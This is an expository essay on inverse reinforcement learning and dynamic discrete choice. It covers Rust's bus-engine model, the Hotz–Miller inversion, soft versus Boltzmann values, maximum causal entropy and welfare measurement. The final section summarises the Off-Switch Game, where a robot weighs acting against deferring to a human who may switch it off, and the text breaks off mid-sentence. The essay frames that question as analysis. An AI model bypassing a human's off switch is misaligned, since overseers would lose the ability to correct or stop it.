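Suppose a worn machine has two periods of use left. The payoff is −2 for keeping a worn machine, 0 for keeping a new one, and −3 for replacing a machine in any condition. If the owner replaces the machine in the first period, it is new in the second; otherwise it stays worn. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 1$.

Nothing follows the last period, so the values there are just the rewards. The owner replaces a worn machine with probability

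$$\pi_2(\text{replace} \mid \text{worn}) = \frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-2} + e^{-3}} = 0.269.$$

Keeping it is better by 1 on observed reward, but 27% of the time the shocks favour replacement by more than that. The average shock to replacing is 1.31 on those occasions. For a new machine, the same formula gives a replacement probability of 0.047. The soft values at the start of the last period are

$$V_2(\text{worn}) = \log(e^{-2} + e^{-3}) = -1.687, \qquad V_2(\text{new}) = \log(e^{0} + e^{-3}) = 0.049.$$

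In the first period the owner also considers what condition the machine will be in next time:

$$Q_1(\text{worn}, \text{keep}) = -2 + 0.9 \times (-1.687) = -3.518,$$
$$Q_1(\text{worn}, \text{replace}) = -3 + 0.9 \times 0.049 = -2.956.$$

Replacing is now better by 0.562, so the owner replaces the machine with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.562}) = 0.637$. The immediate rewards are the same in both periods, but replacement is now more likely than not. An observer who ignored the second period would mistake the log-odds, 0.562, for the difference in immediate reward, which is actually −1.

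### The Hotz–Miller inversion

In 1993 the economists V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to run this calculation backwards. As with the commuter, the log-odds of two actions give the difference in their values, which now include the future:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \sigma \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Such an inversion also exists for other known shock distributions, though it is rarely this simple. The observer can use it without solving the demonstrator's decision problem, because the choice probabilities can be estimated directly from the data.

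The observer then has to remove the part of the difference that comes from the future. The formula for the average shock rearranges to $V(s) = Q(s,a) - \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which holds for any action. In the last period of the machine example, replacing pays the same for a new machine as for a worn one, so that payment cancels:

$$V_2(\text{new}) - V_2(\text{worn}) = \log \frac{\pi_2(\text{replace} \mid \text{worn})}{\pi_2(\text{replace} \mid \text{new})} = \log \frac{0.2689}{0.04743} = 1.735.$$

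A new machine is therefore worth 1.735 more than a worn one in the next period, or $0.9 \times 1.735 = 1.562$ from the point of view of the first. Subtracting this from the first-period difference recovers the gap in immediate reward:

$$r(\text{worn}, \text{replace}) - r(\text{worn}, \text{keep}) = 0.562 - 1.562 = -1.$$

The observer used $\gamma$, $\sigma$, three choice probabilities, the rule for how machines wear, and the assumption that replacement costs the same for any machine. The inversion requires a restriction on the rewards, such as this last assumption. A common one is that the reward of one *anchor action* is known in every state.

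The weak point is the 0.047 probability that the owner replaces a new machine. In records of 100 new machines, the owner would replace about five on average, but might by chance replace only three. The observer would then put the difference in future values at 2.19 and the reward gap at −1.41. With records of only 20 new machines, there is a 38% chance that the owner replaced none, in which case the formula fails because it contains the logarithm of zero. The method depends heavily on actions that people rarely take, and there is the least data on those actions.

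### Estimating the reward from records

Rust's *nested fixed point* method estimates the cost parameters without using the inversion. An outer loop proposes values for the parameters, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for them, and the outer loop moves towards values that make the recorded choices more likely. On Rust's IBM PC, the inner loop took about a minute, and evaluating one proposal on 16,000 bus-months of data took about four minutes. The *conditional choice probability* method of Hotz and Miller replaces the inner loop with observed frequencies. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer solves a few systems of linear equations once, before searching over the weights. This is faster but less precise, because noise in the frequencies carries over into the weights. In 2002 Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed an iterated version, which estimates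 the reward from the observed frequencies, computes the choice probabilities implied by that reward, and repeats the estimation with those probabilities in place of the frequencies. If the process converges, it gives the same answer as the nested method applied to the choices alone. Rawat and Rust describe it as just as statistically efficient as the nested method and faster to compute.

Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd removed the inner loop in another way, by treating the values as extra unknowns and making the Bellman equation a constraint on the search. They reported a large gain in speed, but Rawat and Rust attribute this gain to comparing the method with a slow way of running the inner loop. When the inner loop is run in a faster way, the two methods take roughly the same time.

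### What Rust inferred about Zurcher

For his main estimates, Rust used 104 of the buses, with 8,156 monthly observations, and set the monthly discount factor to 0.9999. He estimated costs separately for the newer buses and for a group bought in 1975. For the newer buses, assuming that running costs rise linearly with mileage, he estimated that replacing an engine cost Zurcher $11.7\,\sigma$ (standard error 2.6) and that monthly running costs rose by $0.0048\,\sigma$ for every 5,000 miles.

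Zurcher also reported that replacing an engine cost $9,499 on average for these buses. Dividing that by 11.7 gives a $\sigma$ of about $810, so running costs rose by about $4 a month for every 5,000 miles. A bus with 200,000 miles on its engine would cost roughly $155 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine. The shocks are much larger, with a standard deviation of over $1,000. For the 1975 buses, the same calculation gives an increase of only $1.70 a month for every 5,000 miles. This is consistent with Zurcher replacing engines in the newer buses 57,600 miles sooner on average, even though each replacement cost about a quarter more.

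Rust then tested whether Zurcher was planning ahead by refitting the model with $\gamma = 0$, so that Zurcher would replace an engine only when that month's costs justified it. This model fit slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.03 for the newer buses and 0.05 for the older ones. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, a later replication, found discrepancies in how researchers had processed the data, but these changed the estimates only modestly and left the p-values essentially the same.

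Changing the assumed discount factor changed the inferred costs far more than the fit. For the newer buses, inferred running costs in units of $\sigma$ rose 23 times faster with mileage if Zurcher was short-sighted than if he planned ahead. A short-sighted manager would need a strong immediate reason to replace an engine, while a patient one would do it to avoid many years of slightly higher costs. Ten years of records gave only moderate evidence about whether Zurcher planned ahead, so an observer who picked the wrong discount factor could predict his replacements nearly as well and still be badly wrong about his costs.

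The data also gave Rust little evidence of how costs rise with mileage. He tried linear, square-root, cubic and other curves, and his test could not reject any of those he managed to fit. He chose between them partly on simplicity and on what he already knew about bus maintenance. He also pointed out that shocks allow an observer to estimate more parameters. If there were no shocks, Zurcher would replace every engine at the same mileage, which can determine at most one cost parameter. Shocks make replacement gradually more frequent as mileage rises, and this pattern can determine several parameters, but the extra estimates are unreliable if the assumptions about the shocks are wrong.

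### Action shocks in inverse reinforcement learning

Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, brought Rust's shocks and the Hotz–Miller method into robotics. They say the shock allows for non-optimal behaviour caused by "some unobserved factor of the environment or agent". But in Rust's account, Zurcher's choices were optimal given everything he knew.

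Their aim was to save computing time. The standard method they compared against, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, solves the decision problem again every time it adjusts the reward. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by averaging the value of each action over the choice probabilities:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) - \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

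If $\pi$ comes from the demonstrations, this is a set of linear equations in $V$. Solving them requires inverting a matrix that depends on the observed choices but not on the reward, so the algorithm inverts it once at the start. Each iteration then takes little computation. The algorithm computes $V$ for the current reward, works out the policy that $V$ implies, and compares how often that policy and the demonstrator encounter each feature of the environment. If the demonstrator encounters a feature more often, the algorithm increases that feature's weight in the reward.

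They tested the algorithm on three simulated tasks:

- In a grid with obstacles, the agent had to reach a target while a random wind blew it off course 30% of the time.
- In a second grid, blocks of neighbouring squares shared a reward, and most blocks were worth nothing.
- In *Objectworld*, the reward of a square depended on its distance from objects of particular colours, and a small neural network had to learn this relationship.

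The new method was two to five times faster on the grids, with the greatest advantage on the largest one. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the time for 50 rounds of adjustment fell from over four hours to 52 minutes. On Objectworld, the new method was about four to six times faster. The advantage also grew with the discount factor, because the standard method takes much longer to solve a problem in which the distant future matters. With enough demonstrations, both methods learned policies about as good as the demonstrator's, judged by the true reward.

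The new method needed more demonstrations to approach the demonstrator's performance. On the grid with shared rewards, both methods did poorly with fewer than 20 demonstrations, but the standard method needed only a moderate number to do well, while the new one needed more than 60. On Objectworld, the standard method needed about 20 and the new one about 40. This is the same problem as with the rarely replaced new machines, but on a larger scale, because few demonstrations pass through many of the grid's squares. The new method therefore suits cases where demonstrations are easy to collect and computing power is scarce. Because the demonstrators were simulated, the experiments test the calculation but not whether shocks of this kind explain the lapses of real people.

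### Drivers in Fortaleza

In *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) applied the model to real drivers. They objected to the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning that people follow a random policy, since drivers do not pick routes by chance. Like Rust, they assumed that drivers choose optimally given what they know.

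Their data came from 272 roadside sensors that read number plates in Fortaleza, Brazil, between 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. on a Friday in September 2017. They treated a gap of more than 30 minutes between sightings as the end of a trip and dropped trips with fewer than six sightings, which left 48,920 trips. The states are the sensor locations, and an action is the choice of the next location. The reward depends on the road distance to the next location and the average travel time. The discount factor is 1, since each trip ends at its destination.

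Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues put travel time and distance on comparable scales and estimated a weight of 13.67 on time and 0.00008 on distance. They concluded that drivers cared mainly about time, which makes sense in rush-hour traffic, when the shortest route is often not the fastest. The weight on distance is almost zero, the lowest value their method allowed, so the data give little sign that drivers minded distance for its own sake.

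They then used the model to predict the next sensor each driver would pass, on trips they had held back:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Table of how often drivers went from each sensor to each other one | 74.1% |
| Random-utility model, using how common each destination was | 69.6% |
| Random-utility model, treating all destinations as equally likely | 64.5% |
| Nearest sensor by travel time | 58.7% |
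| Nearest sensor by distance | 20.7% |

The random-utility model did nearly as well as the table of past movements, although it has only two weights and the table has over 73,000 possible entries. It also did better than picking the sensor with the shortest travel time, which suggests that planning towards a destination explains part of what drivers do.

Conditional independence is a doubtful assumption here. A driver who avoids a neighbourhood because it feels unsafe has the same reason at every junction near it, but the model attributes each detour to an unrelated shock. As a future extension, Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues suggest letting the weights vary between drivers, which would capture some lasting differences in taste.

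The table predicted better, but it contains no trips across a bridge the city has not built yet. With the random-utility model, a planner could put the new travel times into the reward and solve for the routes drivers would take, provided that the weights reflect what drivers care about and the bridge does not change the shocks.

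## Whether the demonstrator allows for future shocks

Rust's model assumes that Zurcher expected new shocks in later months. A state is therefore worth more in the model if it leaves him able to respond to them.

Some methods in inverse reinforcement learning leave this part out. They keep the softmax rule for the present choice but apply it to *hard values* $Q^*(s,a)$, which come from the ordinary Bellman equation and assume optimal behaviour without shocks from the next step onwards:

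$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q^*(s,a)/\sigma}.$$

This is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, named after a formula in physics with the same form. Its demonstrator chooses noisily every day but always plans as if the noise will stop the next day. Ramachandran and Amir used the model in their 2007 Bayesian method. Rawat and Rust say that it treats random choice as optimisation error, and they contrast its hard values with the "internally consistent" soft ones.

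### One door or four

A person in a hallway can go left or right. The room on the left has one door, worth 1. The room on the right has four doors, each worth 0, and the person will go through one of them. There is no discounting, and $\sigma = 1$.

In the hard model, the right-hand room is worth 0, the value of its best door. In the soft model, the person expects a separate shock for each door and expects to pick the door that looks best at the time. With four equal doors, this adds $\log 4 = 1.386$ to the room's expected value. The left-hand room offers no choice, so it is worth 1 in both models.

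| | Hard values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the left-hand room | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the right-hand room | 0 | 1.386 |
| Probability of going left | 0.731 | 0.405 |
| Inferred value of the left door if the person goes left half the time | 0 | 1.386 |

The last row shows the inverse problem, in which the left door's value is unknown. An observer who uses hard values concludes that the left door is worth no more than the others, while one who uses soft values concludes that it is worth 1.386 more, because its value has to make up for the lack of further choice behind it. Both models fit the record perfectly, including the choices inside the right-hand room, where each door gets a quarter of the visits.

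The two observers would make different predictions in new situations. If the person had to choose directly between the left door and one of the right-hand doors, the first observer would predict the left door 50% of the time and the second would predict it 80% of the time. If someone locked two of the right-hand doors, the first observer would still expect the person to go left half the time, while the second would expect it two-thirds of the time.

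The models' predictions can also differ when every state has the same number of actions. In the worn-machine example, a new machine is worth 2 more than a worn one in the last period by hard values, but only 1.735 more by soft values. The soft difference is smaller because soft values include the benefit of future shocks, and the owner of a worn machine is more likely to meet one that makes the other action worthwhile. The chance of replacement in the first period is therefore 69% in the hard model and 64% in the soft model. The gap between the log-sum and the maximum is largest when the options are close in value. As Kang notes, it is never more than $\sigma \log n$ for a choice among $n$ options, although these amounts add up in a long problem. The two models give the same predictions when nothing follows the present choice.

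### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues derived the soft values in 2010 without mentioning shocks. They began from Abbeel and Ng's idea that a policy should accumulate the same total of each feature as the demonstrator. Many policies do this. To choose among them, Ziebart and colleagues used the *principle of maximum entropy*, which is to pick the most random distribution that fits the data, because any other would contain a pattern that the data do not support. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention another justification: this choice minimises the expected prediction loss when an adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the data.

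The measure of randomness is the *causal entropy* of the policy,

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

"Causal" means that each term depends only on what the demonstrator could know when acting, and not on states that came later.

To find the most random policy that matches the demonstrator, the observer gives each feature a weight, which acts as a penalty for missing the demonstrator's total. For any fixed weights, the best policy is a softmax over soft values, where the reward is the sum of the features multiplied by these weights, so the penalty weights also define a reward function. The observer then adjusts the weights and solves again until the totals match. Gleave and Toyer show that, with a reward of this form and plenty of demonstrations, each adjustment goes in the same direction as one that makes the demonstrations more likely (with later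 actions counting for less if there is discounting). Economists who fit Rust's model by maximum likelihood are therefore solving essentially the same optimization problem.

Gleave and Toyer say only that the observer is "(somewhat) justified" in reading the weights as a reward. The caution is sensible, because the derivation doesn't depend on the demonstrator enjoying randomness. Entropy appears in it because the observer wants to assume as little as possible.

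### The equivalence theorem

Later work often moves the entropy into the demonstrator's own objective. In this *maximum-causal-entropy model*, the demonstrator chooses a policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$ is the entropy of the action probabilities in state $s$ and $\lambda$ is the weight on it. Kang proves that this model is equivalent to the action-shock model under the following conditions:

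- Both have the same states, actions, transitions, reward and discount factor. The number of actions is finite, rewards are bounded, and the problem never ends but has $\gamma < 1$.
- The shocks are independent across actions and over time, and they follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1 and mean zero.
- The entropy weight $\lambda$ is 1.

The two models then have the same $Q$ and policy, and every record of states and actions has the same probability under both. If the shocks have some other scale $\sigma$, the equivalence holds with $\lambda = \sigma$.

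The proof compares what happens in a single state. With shocks, the average value of the best action is $\sigma \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$, as the previous section showed. With an entropy bonus, the demonstrator picks action probabilities $q(a)$ to maximise

$$\sum_a q(a)\,\big[Q(s,a) - \sigma \log q(a)\big].$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so $Q(s,a) - \sigma \log q(a)$ must be the same for every action. This means that $q(a)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$, which is the softmax rule. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the common value is $\sigma \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$, which is also the maximum. Both demonstrators therefore value a state by the same formula. Putting this formula into the definition of $Q$ gives the soft Bellman equation in both cases, which has only one solution.

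In the last period, the owner of a worn machine keeps it 73.1% of the time at a payoff of −2 and replaces it 26.9% of the time at −3, for an average payoff of −2.269. The soft value is −1.687, which is higher by 0.582, the entropy of those two probabilities. In the shock model, this 0.582 is the owner's average gain from acting on information that the observer lacks, while in the entropy model it is a reward for being unpredictable.

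No record of states and actions can distinguish these two accounts. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, say that the inferred rewards are also identical, citing a 2015 paper by Ermon and colleagues. Neither account fixes the unit of reward, so van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, set the entropy weight to 1, just as econometricians set $\sigma$ to 1.

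The entropy bonus is hard to justify as a description of people. Rawat and Rust say it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their policy. They mention one possible answer, from Matejka and McKay (2015), who derive softmax choice from a person who gives up some utility to learn about the options before choosing. Entropy measures that loss. Their result covers a single choice, and extending it to a sequence of choices would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

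### Label bias

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) criticises the hard model with an example of three equally good routes from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 start along the same road and split later, while route 3 leaves A by a different road. Under the hard model, a driver at A takes each road half the time, because the best routes along both are equally good. Route 3 gets a probability of 50%, and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. The probabilities would be different on the return trip. The model divides probability among the options at each junction, so routes with fewer branches along the way get more of it. Ziebart and colleagues call this *label bias*, a term from research on labelling sequences such as sentences.

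The demonstrator may even be less likely to take the best route than the worst. If routes 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in units of $\sigma$, the hard model gives them probabilities of 29%, 26% and 45%.

Soft values avoid this. Without discounting, and if every action has a certain result, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the immediate reward plus the soft value of the next state. Multiplying the action probabilities along a route makes all the intermediate soft values cancel:

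$$\Pr(\text{route}) = \prod_t e^{(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t))/\sigma} = \frac{e^{\left(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right)/\sigma}}{e^{V(s_0)/\sigma}}.$$

All routes from the same start share a denominator, so equally good routes are equally likely. With values of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the three routes now have probabilities of 37%, 33% and 30%.

This criticism holds only if people choose between whole routes, or anticipate later choices in the way soft values imply. A driver who looks for the best route along each road, finds a tie and tosses a coin will take route 3 half the time. For that driver, the hard model is correct, and someone using the soft model would wrongly infer that route 3 is better than the other two.

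### Paying for the number of options

The soft model has the opposite problem, because it gives a set of options extra value just for being larger. Four doors worth 0 each are together worth 1.386, and a thousand would be worth 6.9. This is reasonable for four restaurants on a street, because a diner may well prefer a different one each night, but not for four doors that lead to the same corridor or one road that a map lists as four parallel lanes. Merging those four entries into one would raise the predicted share going left from 40% to 73%, although nothing about the person had changed.

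The hard model would also give the left door a probability of only 0.405 if all five doors opened straight off the hallway. Duplicates change its choice probabilities only when they are among the present options, while in the soft model later duplicates change them too.

Without discounting, the value of extra options can even become infinite. A driver outside their house can park, or drive round the block by either of two ways and return to the same spot. Parking is worth 0 and each circuit costs 0.5, with $\sigma = 1$. A hard-model driver circles 1.2 times on average and then parks. For a soft-model driver, the value $V$ of being outside the house would have to satisfy

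$$e^V = 1 + 2e^{-0.5}\,e^V,$$

but $2e^{-0.5}$ is 1.21, so no finite $V$ works. A circuit costs 0.5, and having two ways to drive it is worth 0.69, so this driver would gain by circling forever. Ziebart and colleagues note that the model can break down like this even when every reward is negative, but that the rewards it infers from trips that ended cannot have this problem. The inferred reward has to absorb the difference. An observer who fitted the soft model to the hard-model driver, who circles 1.2 times, would infer that a circuit costs 1.29 rather than 0.5.

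### The mean of the shocks

The equivalence theorem requires shocks with mean zero. Kang shows that in a problem that never ends, a mean of $\mu$ raises the value of every action by $\gamma\mu/(1-\gamma)$ and so leaves the policy unchanged. A nonzero mean doesn't change the policy in the two-room example either, because going left and going right both lead to exactly one more decision.

But some actions end an episode, and the shocks end with it. Each further decision then adds another $\mu$, so the demonstrator will appear to like making decisions. Suppose someone can either stop now or continue through ten more steps, each with one available action and a reward of 0. With $\sigma = 1$, no discounting and mean-zero shocks, this person continues half the time. The standard Gumbel distribution has a mean of 0.577, so if the observer forgets to subtract it, continuing appears to be worth 5.77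 more, and the predicted probability of continuing rises to 99.7%.

In the inverse problem, an observer who made this mistake and saw the person continue half the time would infer a cost of 0.577 for each step, and could easily mistake it for impatience or tiredness. The entropy model corresponds to shocks with a mean of zero, since a step with only one action has no entropy and so earns no bonus.

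### Trajectory entropy and risk

Ziebart and colleagues (2008) maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Gleave and Toyer split this entropy into the causal entropy of the policy and the entropy of the transitions. If each action has only one possible result, the transition entropy is zero, and maximising trajectory entropy is the same as maximising causal entropy. Otherwise, maximising trajectory entropy also credits the demonstrator for randomness in the environment, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy".

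For example, a driver can take a main road worth 0 or a shortcut across a railway. The shortcut is worth 2 if the level crossing is open and −4 if it is shut, with equal probability, so its average value is −1. With $\sigma = 1$ and causal entropy, the driver takes the shortcut 27% of the time. Trajectory entropy adds $\log 2 = 0.69$ to the value of the shortcut just because the crossing is unpredictable, so the driver takes it 42% of the time.

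The formula that Ziebart and colleagues actually used for random environments is more extreme. It makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, multiplied by the probabilities of its transitions. They offered this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Here it gives the shortcut a weight of

$$\tfrac12 e^{2} + \tfrac12 e^{-4} = 3.70,$$

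compared with 1 for the main road, so the predicted share is 79%. The formula treats the driver as able to choose an open crossing by paying a "log cost", in Gleave and Toyer's phrase. The lucky trip is worth 2, less 0.69 for its probability of one half, and the unlucky trip hardly counts.

If a cautious driver takes the shortcut 27% of the time and an observer knows that a shut crossing is worth −4, this formula implies that the shortcut is worth −0.33 when the crossing is open. The driver dislikes the risk of a shut crossing, but the observer would wrongly conclude that the driver dislikes the shortcut even when the crossing is open. Causal entropy removes this error, which is why Ziebart adopted it in 2010.

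### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues compared the soft and hard models on real drivers in the same 2008 paper. They collected GPS records of 25 taxi drivers covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, and split them into about 13,000 trips. After dropping roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. Their road network has over 300,000 segments. Each turn always leads to the same road segment, so the problem with trajectory entropy does not arise. The reward depends on 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of left turns.

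| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Hard values, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Hard values, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Soft values | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The soft model's advantage over each of the others was significant at the 1% level. Rawat and Rust say it correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths, but that figure is the average share of a trip's distance that it predicted correctly. It predicted at least 90% of the route on only 53% of trips.

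The soft model also gave a typical recorded route nearly three times as much probability as the hard model did. This comparison may favour the soft model, because Ziebart and colleagues fitted it within a limited set of reasonably good routes, so it did not have to spread probability over poor ones. The lowest-cost routes are a fairer test of the two sets of inferred rewards, and on these the soft model is ahead by about one percentage point of distance and two of trips. This is modest evidence in favour of soft values for experienced drivers in a city they know, but little evidence about people in unfamiliar situations, who may not know what choices they will face later.

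The soft model also inferred a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. Drivers may really dislike such routes. But more segments usually mean more junctions, and the soft model assigns a value to having a choice at each one. If drivers did not value those choices, part of the penalty could be a correction for that added value.

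## Whether the shock is a reason or a mistake

A Pittsburgh taxi driver who leaves the usual route may know about roadworks or may have missed a turning. The softmax formula gives the detour the same probability in both cases, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to help. The driver would welcome a reminder about a missed turning but not directions back into the roadworks.

### Four accounts of the shock

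Economists in the tradition of McFadden and Rust treat the shock as a *reason*, meaning a taste or circumstance that the chooser knows about and the observer does not. On this view, the commuter who drives on 12% of mornings has a good reason each time, such as a parcel to collect on the way home.

Psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce often studied judgements that can be wrong, and there the shock is a *mistake*. If a judge picks the lighter of two weights, a pair of scales will show the error, although no instrument does the same for the train and the car. The Boltzmann-rational model applies this idea to decisions. To illustrate how such mistakes could arise, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, use the *drift diffusion model* that the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. A person collects noisy evidence about two options, and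 at every instant the running total moves by $\alpha(u_1 - u_2)$ plus random noise. The person picks option 1 if the total reaches a threshold $b$ and option 2 if it reaches $-b$. When the steps are small and the noise has unit variance, this gives

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\alpha b (u_1 - u_2)}},$$

which is the softmax rule with $\sigma = 1/(2\alpha b)$. Someone who waits for more evidence has a higher threshold and makes fewer mistakes.

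People may also *like randomness*. In 2015 Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki characterised a general model of this kind, called *perturbed utility*. The person chooses the probabilities $p_j$ themselves, to maximise

$$\sum_j p_j u_j - c(p),$$

where the cost $c$ is lower when the probabilities are more even. If $c$ is $\sigma \sum_j p_j \log p_j$, the result is again the softmax rule. The model doesn't require a taste for gambling. It also describes a cautious person who is unsure how much they will like each option and spreads the risk, which is why *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) connects it to uncertain taste shocks.

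The last account is *costly attention*, or rational inattention, from which Matějka and McKay derived softmax choice. In their model, learning about the options costs $\sigma$ times the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. The person decides how closely to look, and the best strategy gives

$$P_i = \frac{P_i^0\, e^{u_i/\sigma}}{\sum_j P_j^0\, e^{u_j/\sigma}},$$

where $P_i^0$ is how often the person picks option $i$ across all the situations they might be in. If the options look equally good in advance, the $P^0$ terms cancel and leave the softmax rule. Otherwise the choice also depends on what the person expected before looking. Suppose that the better way to work is worth 2 and the other 0, and that $\sigma = 1$. If delays make the car better on half of all mornings, the commuter checks roughly and picks the better option 88% of the time. If the train is better on 90%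 of mornings, checking isn't worth the effort and the commuter takes the train every day.

### What an assistant should do

Suppose an assistant books the commuter's travel. It knows that the train has a utility of 2, the car has a utility of 0 and the shocks have a scale of 1, but it cannot see each morning's shocks. It can either let the commuter choose or always book the train.

If the shocks are reasons, choosing freely is worth the log-sum, 2.127, and always taking the train is worth 2. A commuter who is made to take the train every day therefore loses 0.127 a day on average. The whole loss comes from the mornings when the commuter would have driven, because on those mornings the car is worth 2.127 on average and the train only 1.06.

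If the shocks are mistakes, they affect the choice but add nothing to what the commuter gets from it. Choosing freely is then worth $0.881 \times 2 = 1.762$ a day. Always booking the train is worth 2, a gain of 0.238 a day.

The two values of free choice differ by 0.365, which is the entropy of the commuter's choice:

$$-0.881 \log 0.881 - 0.119 \log 0.119 = 0.365.$$

As with the worn machine, this is the average shock to the chosen option. Someone who thinks the shocks are reasons counts it as a benefit, while someone who thinks they are mistakes leaves it out.

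The shocks could be mistakes on some mornings and reasons on the rest. In that case, always booking the train is the better policy once mistakes account for more than 35% of mornings. The share of mornings that are mistakes cannot be estimated from the commuter's log, because the log would look the same at 0% and at 100%.

A weighted coin shows how a liking for randomness differs from having reasons:

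| What the shock is | Commuter chooses | Always the train | Coin that picks the train 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | 2.127 | 2 | 1.762 |
| Mistake | 1.762 | 2 | 1.762 |
| Liking for randomness | 2.127 | 2 | 2.127 |

A coin flip does not depend on the parcel, so it is a poor substitute for the choice of a commuter with reasons. But if the commuter enjoys the entropy itself, a coin provides just as much of it. It is hard to believe that a typical commuter enjoys entropy, which supports Rawat and Rust's objection to treating entropy as something people care about.

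A liking for variety is more plausible, but entropy does not measure variety. A commuter who drives every eighth day has variety without randomness. The log could distinguish this commuter, who never drives two days running, from one who randomises independently each morning and drives with probability 12% whatever they did the day before.

If attention takes effort, the best help is information. In the example where delays make the car better on half of all mornings, the commuter's choices give a utility of 1.762, but the effort of checking for delays reduces this to 1.434. An assistant that checks for delays itself and tells the commuter raises the utility to 2, while one that always books the train lowers it to 1.

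### The log-sum as a measure of welfare

Economists often use the log-sum to measure how much a change in the available options helps or harms people. Kenneth Small and Harvey Rosen set out the method in 1981, and transport planners use it to value new services. They compute the log-sum before and after the change and divide the difference by the utility of one pound. For the commuter, a fare rise of £3 cancelled the train's advantage of 2 units of utility, so one unit is worth £1.50. Access to a car is then worth 19p a day.

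The method treats every shock as a reason, and this assumption can change the size of an effect or even its sign. Consider two changes:

- After the £3 fare rise, the log-sum falls from 2.127 to 0.693, a loss of £2.15 a day. This is less than £3 because the commuter switches to the car on many mornings. If the shocks are mistakes, average utility falls from 1.762 to 0, a loss of £2.64.
- A new bus with a utility of 0 raises the log-sum to 2.239, a gain of 17p a day. If the shocks are mistakes, the bus is just another way to go wrong. The train's share falls to 79% and average utility falls to 1.574, a loss of 28p.

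Adding an option never lowers the log-sum, so a planner who relies on it cannot conclude that people have too many confusing choices.

### Which choices count

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to measure welfare when people choose inconsistently. By their definition, one option is better for a person than another if, among the choices that count, the person never picks the second when the first is available. A choice doesn't count if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking left, although the traffic comes from the right. This mistake isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a car.

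This rule cannot rank the train and the car for the commuter, who has chosen each when the other was available. It would rank the train higher if the commuter drove only after misreading the timetable, because those mornings would not count. Under the softmax rule, every option has some chance of being chosen, so with a long enough log of choices this rule ranks nothing unless the observer has grounds for discarding the rarer ones.

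Economists disagree about whether an observer should discard any choices as evidence of preferences. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer have argued that economics should define welfare by what people choose, without using evidence about their mental processes. Their position protects people from experts who dismiss choices the experts disapprove of, but it treats a missed turning and a detour around roadworks as equally good evidence of what a driver wants. Bernheim and Rangel's approach can distinguish the two, but it requires someone to decide what counts as a misunderstanding. That is easy for the American visitor, because everyone agrees that the visitor wants to cross the road alive. It is harder to classify the choice of a commuter who drives because it is raining and then regrets it in traffic.

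### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine should leave a decision to a person who makes mistakes. A robot proposes an action worth $U$ to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait while the person decides whether to allow the action or press the off switch. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain about $U$.

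If the person never makes a mistake, the robot loses nothing by waiting for their decision, because they allow good actions and block bad ones. The robot gains by waiting if there is any chance that its own best guess is wrong. A person who pressed the switch at random would provide no information, and the robot would do at least as well by following its own guess.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the person choose by the softmax rule, with the noise counting as error. If the robot is certain that $U = 2$, waiting is worth 1.762 and acting is worth 2, as in the commuter example. Suppose instead that the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\kappa$. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best guess is

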